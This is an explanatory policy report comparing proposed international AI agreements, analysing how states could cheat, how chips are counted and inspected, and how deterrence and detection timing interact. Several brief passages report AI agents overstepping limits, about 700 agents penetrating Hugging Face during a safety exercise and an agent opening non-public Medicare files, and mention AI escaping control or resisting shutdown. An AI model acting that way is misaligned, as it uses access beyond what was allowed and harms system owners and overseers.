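# International AI Agreements Compared: Monitoring, Enforcement and Resistance to Defection

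## Forms of defection and the test for a robust agreement

In an international AI agreement, states, or companies under their jurisdiction, limit, pace, inspect or share the development of advanced AI. Advocates fear harms that cross borders, such as AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or AI systems that escape human control. Apart from voluntary pledges and some diplomatic contacts, such agreements remain proposals. The usual objection is that a rival would sign and then cheat.

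Six families of proposal recur. Under voluntary pacing, companies or governments promise to slow down or to share warnings, with no penalty for breaking the promise. Under inspected development, states go on building advanced AI while an international agency checks that they follow common safety rules. In a verified US–China slowdown, such as Plan A from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the two leading powers would count each other's chips and pause together. A treaty halting frontier training would forbid every member to train models above a set size. A single international project would move the most advanced work into one jointly run institution. Deterrence by threatened sabotage needs no treaty. Each power warns its rivals that it will disable any AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine proposals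 for new bodies under seven models, but several of those models, such as scientific panels, do not restrain anyone.

Defection means breaking or leaving an agreement to gain an advantage. It also covers development by a state that never joined. Monitoring means gathering information about what parties do, and verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping the rules. Enforcement is whatever stops, punishes or reverses a violation once others know of it.

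### Why rivals who want restraint may still cheat

States can be tempted to defect even when both sides would gain from restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this with illustrative payoffs for a pause between two leading AI powers. Each gets 2.5 if both pause but only 1.0 if both race, mainly because Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race and 10% in a joint pause. A state that secretly advances while its rival pauses gets 3.2, because it alone takes the strategic prize, and the rival gets 0.6.

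A state therefore gets a higher payoff from advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). If both states reason this way, they end up in a race, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments may defect out of fear as well as greed. A government may sign in good faith and cheat later because it suspects that its rival has already started, and the one that waits loses the difference between 1.0 and 0.6. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore treats verification as close to a precondition, because states may refuse to limit their own AI at all if they cannot check that others are doing the same.

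### Why AI chips are the usual point of control

Most proposals start from computing hardware because inspectors need something physical they can count, and software and data are easy to copy and leave little trace. "Compute" is the usual short name for computing power and the chips that supply it.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers by running huge quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting it. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions or do work. Both consist of arithmetic operations on chips, and each operation is one FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s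 would need almost five months for a training run of this size.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

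AI chips suit control for several reasons. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that they are specialised and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Large-scale use, as Baker and colleagues define it, takes thousands of chips running for multiple months. Few firms can make them, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* attributes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Design is also a bottleneck. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* reports that a cutting-edge design takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees.

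For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching the world for secret data centres. The paper adds that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a violator may not need one conspicuous building.

A few suppliers dominate the AI chip supply chain, but China also makes some of its own chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The stock is also large enough for small counting errors to matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A 1% error would be about 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the 80,000 that Epoch AI lists for the largest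 AI data centre of August 2024.

Declared compute means AI chips whose location a party has reported and which inspectors can visit. A covert project is AI development hidden from the other parties, on chips that a state never declared or has diverted. Counting declared chips is easier than determining how they are used, because the same chips can do training or inference and a count does not show which.

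### Four forms of defection

In a secret breach, a party stays in the agreement and appears to comply while violating it. It can misreport what its declared chips are doing, or it can run a covert project. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give an example of a covert project in which a state smuggles some chips to a secret data centre and reports them as lost in transit.

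In an open breach, a party expels inspectors or restarts forbidden training in data centres that everyone knows about, and bets that nobody will respond in time or at all.

Withdrawal breaks no rule. The party gives whatever notice the treaty requires and leaves, taking its chips, its models and its trained staff along.

Development by a non-party occurs when a state that never joined the agreement builds what the members have promised not to build, perhaps with chips rented from someone else's data centres.

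Measures that work well against one form of defection can be useless against another. Inspectors, chip registers and whistleblower schemes all work by exposing secret breaches, so they have nothing to expose when a government announces its breach. An agreement that provides only for verification also leaves each party with a large stock of working chips, which both sides can turn to the forbidden work at once if the deal collapses. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang". Locks built into the chips could slow that switch. But a state that secretly found a way around the locks would gain more than an ordinary cheater, since its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

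Penalties are similarly limited. A treaty can prescribe sanctions for a member that violates it, but a state that has lawfully withdrawn or never signed has no obligations under it. Members would need leverage from outside the treaty, such as refusing to sell that state chips. This may cripple a country with no chip industry but do little to a former member that already owns a million chips. Members would also have to rely on their own satellites, intercepts and informants to monitor a non-party, because treaty inspectors have no right to enter it.

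### Deterrence: when cheating fails to pay

Researchers have formally studied cheating on treaties for decades. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector faces a party that may have an interest in violating its obligations, and the mathematician looks for an inspection scheme that will induce the party to comply.

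A stripped-down version is enough here. Let *G* be what a party gains from cheating undetected and *L* what it loses if caught, both measured against what it would have had by complying. Let *p* be the probability of detection. The expected return from cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

and cheating fails to pay when this is negative, that is, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the prize is nine times the penalty (*G* = 9*L*), the threshold is 9*L*/10*L*, so the chance of detection must exceed 90%. Even a monitoring system that caught four covert projects in five would not be enough, because the cheater's expected return would be 0.2 × 9*L* − 0.8 × *L* = *L*. If the penalty is instead nine times the prize, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

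The penalty therefore matters as much as the sensors. If *L* is zero, the threshold is 100%, which no real monitoring system can pass. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters only a violator who expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Ikle particularly doubted responses that only restore the military position from before the agreement, because a cheater who risks no more than that has little to lose.

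Gan's figures give a lower threshold. *G* is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and *L* is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The loss comes from the other side restarting its own programme, which leads to a race that is dangerous for the cheater too, rather than from a fine or sanction. But at a 32% chance of detection, a state that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time, which is a poor margin if the agreement exists to prevent a catastrophe.

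### Timeliness: when detection comes too late

A violation discovered after the violator has reached its goal might as well have stayed secret. Inspection theorists use the term critical time, which *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines as the longest interval within which inspectors must detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its objectives. For AI the limit comes from breakout time, the time a party needs, once it starts to violate, to reach the capability that the agreement is meant to prevent. The condition is

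time to detect + time to decide + time to disrupt < breakout time.

Gan's scenario includes one case that passes the test and one that fails. Two powers pause, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. It needs more than six because, in Gan's calibration, about four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. If monitoring takes ten months to find the breach and the leader decides and acts at once, the agreement passes because the leader responds two months before the follower would catch up.

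If both sides comply for a year, the capability gap stays the same, but the stock of chips keeps growing because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating then needs only 8.61 months to overtake the leader. The same ten-month monitoring system would detect the breach about six weeks too late, so the agreement fails even before anyone has broken a rule.

Governments also take time to decide. If they need one month to weigh the evidence and two to act on it, the total is 13 months, which fails on the first day too. There is even less time when rivals are closely matched. A follower still six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months.

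The two conditions combine into one, because the *p* in the deterrence formula has to be the probability of detection *in time*. Gan models discoveries as random events that occur at a steady average rate. For a 32% chance of discovery within a 12-month window, the average wait can be at most about 31 months, which sounds achievable. For the 90% chance needed when *G* = 9*L*, it can be at most about five months. Two years into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 5.74 months, that limit falls to about two and a half months.

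### How far to trust the arithmetic

The values of *G* and *L* have to be guessed, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Aarne and Petrie make a different set of guesses, and their result depends heavily on them. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and calculate the value of cheating by multiplying the worth of winning the race, the chance that the race does not end in catastrophe, and the chance that the first defector wins it. If victory is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. If victory is worth 2, that threshold falls to about 56%.

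Fear of AI affects the result as much as any inspection system does. If victory is worth 2 but the race carries a 33% risk of catastrophe, the required chance of winning rises back to about 75%. If the risk is above 50%, even a government certain to win would do better to comply. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary is harder to deter. Setting every catastrophe risk in Gan's formulas to zero raises the detection threshold from 32% to 70%. The same treaty, with the same inspectors, could therefore deter one government but not another that fears AI less.

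Fear of a race can also stop the leader from punishing a breach. When Gan replaces the mild risks above with those of his underlying scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed three-year pause carries 2.3%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart its programme. A follower that understands this expects no retaliation if caught, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to restart becomes credible again only after about six months of safety research has made a race survivable enough.

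Mistakes can also cause an agreement to fail. Deterrence depends on how likely a government thinks detection is, and a leader whose security service insists that a site can't be detected will act as though *p* were close to zero. Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Real warnings are often ambiguous, and a false one could bring down an agreement that both sides were keeping. So the two conditions are more useful for finding where a proposal would fail than for certifying that it would hold.

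### Five questions for every proposal

1. What do the monitors watch? It may be chips, data centres, training runs, staff, or only what companies choose to report. Whatever lies outside their view is where a sensible violator will go.
2. How likely are they to see a secret breach? Misuse of declared compute and a covert project need separate estimates. A proposal may do well on the first and have little to offer on the second beyond national intelligence and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request.
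3. How soon would they see it? The answer means something only beside an estimate of breakout time, and that estimate needs revising as chips accumulate and methods improve.
4. Who can act on a violation, and who can block action? A body that needs the consent of the accused, or of the accused's allies, may take longer to decide than the violator takes to finish. If it never decides, *L* is zero.
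5. What does each party hold if the deal ends? Chips, trained models and experienced staff stay with whoever has them, and they settle how tempting it is to withdraw or to break the agreement openly.

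## Voluntary commitments and the US–China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have taken the least demanding position, which is that governments should talk, warn each other of accidents and compare how they test AI models, while leaving AI development unlimited.

### What the two governments agreed in September

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that more than two years then passed without another. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents added a channel for incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September.

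In the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November 2026, and agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same two commitments as item seven. The texts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said that both leaders had adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI), in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps "AI".

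The United States and China have each promised to attend a meeting and to help set up a line of communication. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) found in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what either side would have to tell the other. Neither government set a deadline for giving a warning, and the AI passages do not limit training, chips or the release of models.

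The US–China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already lead those talks, also head the dialogue and have held a first session, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Both governments kept the arrangement narrow but explain it differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. When a journalist suggested that the new mechanism mostly followed American thinking, China's foreign ministry spokesman replied that China still wanted the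 United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and would also talk to Washington, according to etnet's *中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*.

Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda in a New York speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said Americans should have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. His remarks are not binding, but they show what the US side thinks the dialogue is for.

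### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to the US broadcaster VOA. The two leaders did issue a written joint declaration with President Putin of Russia that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

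Without a text, it is hard to say what either leader accepted. In an interview covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", which might include a drone's choice of target. He also said that no major military operation should be launched without a human, which might cover only the opening order. "Involvement" is also vague, since even an officer who approves every machine recommendation in two seconds is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

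The understanding also concerns only how armed forces use AI. Both countries could honour it perfectly and still race to build more capable systems.

Trump has since hinted at more. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times, that Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd lists no specific guardrails, and the White House had not answered the newspaper's questions by publication. At the summit, Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. The two countries also continued to compete over technology. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres.

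### What the companies have promised

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were mainly worried about automated AI research and development, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. They wanted the ability to slow down later but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

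The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the letter's signatories gave no specific justification for claiming that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, or that pacing is a good answer. IFP found some evidence for the first claim and thought the other two plausible but hard to measure. It also called "pacing" too vague to guide policy and offered a conditional version, in which analysts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If companies crossed one of those thresholds, government would give them incentives to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

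Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". First, companies would host embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company. Second, the industry would coordinate its pace. Third, governments would cooperate globally. The last two steps depend on rivals. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, as the news agency ANI reported.

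Embedded evaluators could see more than an outsider who reads a company's published reports, because they could examine unreleased models that the company uses internally. But they work there at the company's invitation, and a promise by two American companies does not give anyone access to a Chinese laboratory or a secret government project.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

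### Binding rules in one region

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on developers that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) in the European Union, wherever those developers are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about one fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, and must report serious incidents without undue delay.

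The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The loss on being caught (*L* in the deterrence formula) is therefore well above zero for a company that wants European customers.

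The EU AI Act lets the EU discipline a commercial developer that hides an incident, but gives it almost no power over a government that builds a secret model for its own use. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Commission has no authority over a laboratory that offers nothing in Europe.

### The case for modest steps

Proponents of modest steps think the main advantage of such steps is that they demand little. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the US–China dialogue should stay a non-negotiated exchange of technical practice and not become an arms-control deal. They would limit it to shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models.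 They also want technical experts to join the senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

This kind of exchange needs very little trust. If Chinese engineers describe a test that exposes a dangerous weakness, American engineers can run it on their own models and see whether it works. Neither side has to admit inspectors or disclose where its chips are. By contrast, the value of a treaty limit to one side depends on whether the other side keeps it.

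The incident channel also addresses the danger that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, which a cap on training would leave in place. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. If they had penetrated a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had sent them. A prompt call from Washington would give Chinese investigators an explanation to compare with their own evidence, though it would not prove that Washington was not responsible.

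Modest steps could also prepare for stricter ones. Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. A verified slowdown would also need reporting rules and expert contacts. IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities.

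Dialogue may also change the incentives to cheat. A government that fears AI less is harder to deter, as Gan's figures showed, and evidence from real incidents could make a sceptical government more cautious. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who directs an institute at the Chinese think tank CICIR, supports the dialogue and suggests an incident notification system, but is less hopeful about restraint. Li describes AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides speed up even as calls to slow down grow louder, because neither will pause alone.

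Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most that the US–China relationship can accommodate. If he is right, neither government would sign the ideal treaty that some critics compare the channel with.

### The five questions

The September arrangement has no monitors. Each government relies on what the other chooses to tell it and what its own intelligence services find. Embedded evaluators and auditors examine particular companies from the inside, but nobody counts chips or visits data centres on behalf of a foreign state.

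*How likely are they to see a secret breach?* Neither government has promised to limit development, so a covert project would not be a breach. A state could secretly breach its commitments by withholding news of an incident or letting AI make military decisions alone. It might well stay silent if a report would reveal a weakness in its networks or an ability it wanted to hide, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The other side would have to learn of an unreported incident from its own computer logs or spies. Even these might not reveal a breach of the Shenzhen understanding, since a strike ordered by software can look the same from outside as one ordered by an officer.

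One case shows how long it can take a government to learn of an AI incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. In Gan's scenario, a cheating follower needs 12 months at the start of a pause, so an 84-day delay would use up almost a quarter of that time before anyone had decided what to do. After two years of pause, it would use up nearly half of the time available.

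The Medicare delay is only one case, and it combines the time taken to notice the intrusion with the time taken to report it. It shows that a foreign government can wait months to learn of an incident even when the source is a commercial company and no state is known to be hiding anything. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate cheating, because an agent that enters someone else's system may leave traces for the owner to find, whereas a covert training run need not touch a foreign computer at all. A state hiding such a run would not report it, so the delay in discovering it would depend entirely on the other side's intelligence.

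*Who can act on a violation, and who can block action?* Neither government has announced a procedure for judging complaints, or a penalty for staying silent about an incident. An injured government could break off the dialogue or retaliate through trade, but it could do either without an agreement. These gaps may not matter for routine accidents, because a government gains little by hiding them and so *G* is also small. They matter when an incident would expose a military programme or a large lead, because *G* is then large and the agreement adds almost nothing to *L*.

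If the deal ends, each party keeps everything it has, including what it built while the deal was in force. Collapse would not release a compute overhang, because no party has idled any chips. But a state that wants to race also has no reason to leave, since it can race at full speed without breaking any of its commitments.

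## Inspected development under an international agency

Inspected development would let states keep building advanced AI as long as outsiders can check how they do it. The US–China dialogue gives no one the right to make such checks. An inspection agreement would send inspectors into data centres and laboratories, and would restrict a project only if they found something wrong. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries with nuclear reactors do not divert the fuel to bombs.

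### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all its nuclear material.

A state begins by declaring what nuclear material it holds, where the material is, and how its nuclear plants are designed. Inspectors compare each plant's books with the state's reports, then count, weigh and sample the material. The IAEA likens this to auditing a bank. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because a trace of highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work.

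Inspectors use equipment to monitor sites between visits. *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives as examples video cameras over stores of used fuel and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with reactor parts. Figures the IAEA circulated in 2021 list 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras. The agency now has more than 275 inspectors for over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

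Inspectors need to notice a theft sooner when a state could turn the material into a weapon faster. The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, for example). IAEA training slides give a detection goal of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that are nearly ready for use, three months for the same materials inside used fuel, and twelve months for uranium that still needs enriching.

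These goals roughly match the time a state would need to convert each material, which leaves other governments little time to decide and respond. They are also only targets. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA accepted the underlying numbers in the 1970s as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

When a state's records do not match its nuclear material, the IAEA first asks the state to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. Referral to the Council did not stop North Korea from building nuclear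 weapons.

Inspectors once concentrated on what states had declared, so they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in the early 1990s. According to the IAEA (2013), its Board then asked it to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 the Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors access to more places in states that accept it. But most of the information the IAEA uses still comes from the state under inspection.

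### What carries over to chips and models

The accounting carries over well to chips because they are physical objects. An agency could give each chip an identity number, register its owner and visit it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each type of equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies.

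An AI inspector who finds every chip in place must still learn what the chips have been computing, because a developer can misuse a chip without moving it or leaving physical residue to sample. A state that wants to make a bomb from reactor fuel, by contrast, has to remove the fuel, which leaves a shortfall in the records. The IAEA's agreements also cover diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a weapon.

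An agency would also need its own version of the significant quantity. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, at the chip speed used earlier for Grok 4, a violator would need about 96,000 H100s to finish a run between perfect monthly checks, but only 8,000 between annual checks. Those 8,000 chips are about one in 1,900 of the world's stock. Unlike the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, the limit would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

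The nuclear precedent is weakest for the countries that matter most to an AI agreement. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA inspects some of them. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 covers only "selected facilities" in these states and allows for material withdrawn from safeguards under the agreements. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers much more thoroughly than the IAEA does.

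### A treaty that can pause a model

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which a developer may continue development unless auditors find an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

The treaty would apply to any model whose training exceeds a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise this threshold. Scholefield and colleagues do not choose a number, but the international proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000.

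Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and governance. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development and at the end, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could examine the developer's security, for instance whether a thief could steal the model. They could also review its governance, meaning how it manages risks and whether its staff take safety seriously. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use, and inspectors could visit sites routinely or at short notice.

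If the safety institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, development pauses. The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to the member states. The provisions list no penalty for a government that lets training continue, and they do not specify how many institutes must agree to a pause.

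A rule for disagreements would be important because each institute might have full access only to its own country's models. Scholefield and colleagues think this is likely because of security clearances, and expect institutes to recognise each other's findings. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models. If a government backed a dangerous project, its own employees would have to report it. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could do the inspections, which would reduce suspicion between states. Foreign inspectors at a data centre would still have to rely on the home institute for anything that only its testers had seen.

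### Access to chips in return for oversight

Belfield's blueprint has an answer to the missing penalty. It begins with domestic law. Companies would notify their government before training a model above about 10²⁶ FLOP, and later they might need its approval. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed its safety tests. An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that members follow them. It would begin by comparing companies' conduct with their published policies and eventually send auditors into data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help members to benefit from the technology. (The blueprint's last part is a joint AI project run by the United States and its allies.)

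The penalty comes from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, just as the NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states outside IAEA safeguards. The restriction would apply equally to states that refused to join and states that failed an inspection. Sales could resume once a state met the standards.

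To stop smuggling, members would register chips from the factory to the data centre. Belfield thinks the register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If chips disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible. Random audits would check the records.

This arrangement avoids the Security Council veto. The agency makes the finding, but exporting governments apply the penalty and do not need the accused state's consent. Nearly all the important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could act together.

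Denying a violator new chips works slowly, however. Belfield argues that states cannot rely on stockpiles, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. That is a serious threat to a country that wants to stay at the frontier for a decade, but much less so to one trying to finish a single forbidden project with the chips it already has. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, well before a lack of new chips would hurt much. Belfield also suggests chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews their permission to run. That would act faster, but only on chips that had the feature when the violator bought them.

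### Red lines

Red-line proposals prohibit a list of specific dangers and permit everything else. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such a list by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The organisers leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats but give two kinds of examples.

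Some examples restrict what people may do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others restrict what an AI system can do and would bar developers from building one that copies itself without human authorisation or that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it.

Some red lines on how AI is used would be as hard to check from outside as the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. If an agreement bans a dangerous ability instead, inspectors can test AI systems for it before any harm occurs.

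Under the call's proposal, a failed audit or evidence of a prohibited use would trigger action. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish companies that broke the rules, while an international body would verify compliance. The call proposes "severe penalties" under national law but does not specify a penalty for a government that crosses a red line itself.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* suggests making a country's access to global markets depend on whether an international audit finds that its AI rules meet common standards. Exclusion would hurt a country that sells AI abroad. A secret military project has no foreign customers to lose, and auditors who review a country's laws could easily miss it. If the audit did uncover the project, the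 rest of the country's AI industry would lose market access.

### The case for lighter rules

Supporters argue that states are more likely to join and stay in an agreement that lets them keep most of what they want. Belfield notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA, which helps states with peaceful nuclear technology as well as carrying out inspections. An AI agency could offer computing facilities and training. The direct burden would fall on the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and Belfield expects compliance to cost little compared with a run.

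Red lines may be easier still to accept. The call's organisers say that participants at all six of their workshops, in five countries, independently raised the same six areas of danger, including loss of control and help making weapons of mass destruction. People who attend such workshops probably favour regulation already. But the call's signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, so the idea has some support inside the industry in both the United States and China.

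Lighter rules can also reduce the incentive to cheat. Gan values a joint pause at 2.5 for each side. If a state allowed to keep building valued compliance at 2.9, a figure chosen for illustration, the gain from cheating would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 and the loss if caught would rise from 1.5 to 1.9. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would then drop from 32% to about 14%. Cheating might also be worth less than Gan assumes, because the rivals have not stopped building.

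This calculation assumes that inspections make continued development about as safe as a pause. If dangerous models pass their audits, compliance could be worth less than 2.5, which would eliminate the advantage.

Inspected development shortens breakout time because every member keeps its largest data centres running and its newest models at hand. A violator therefore starts close to whatever the agreement prohibits, and might need only to skip a test or remove a safeguard. Monthly visits would be too slow to catch that, so inspectors would need to watch continuously.

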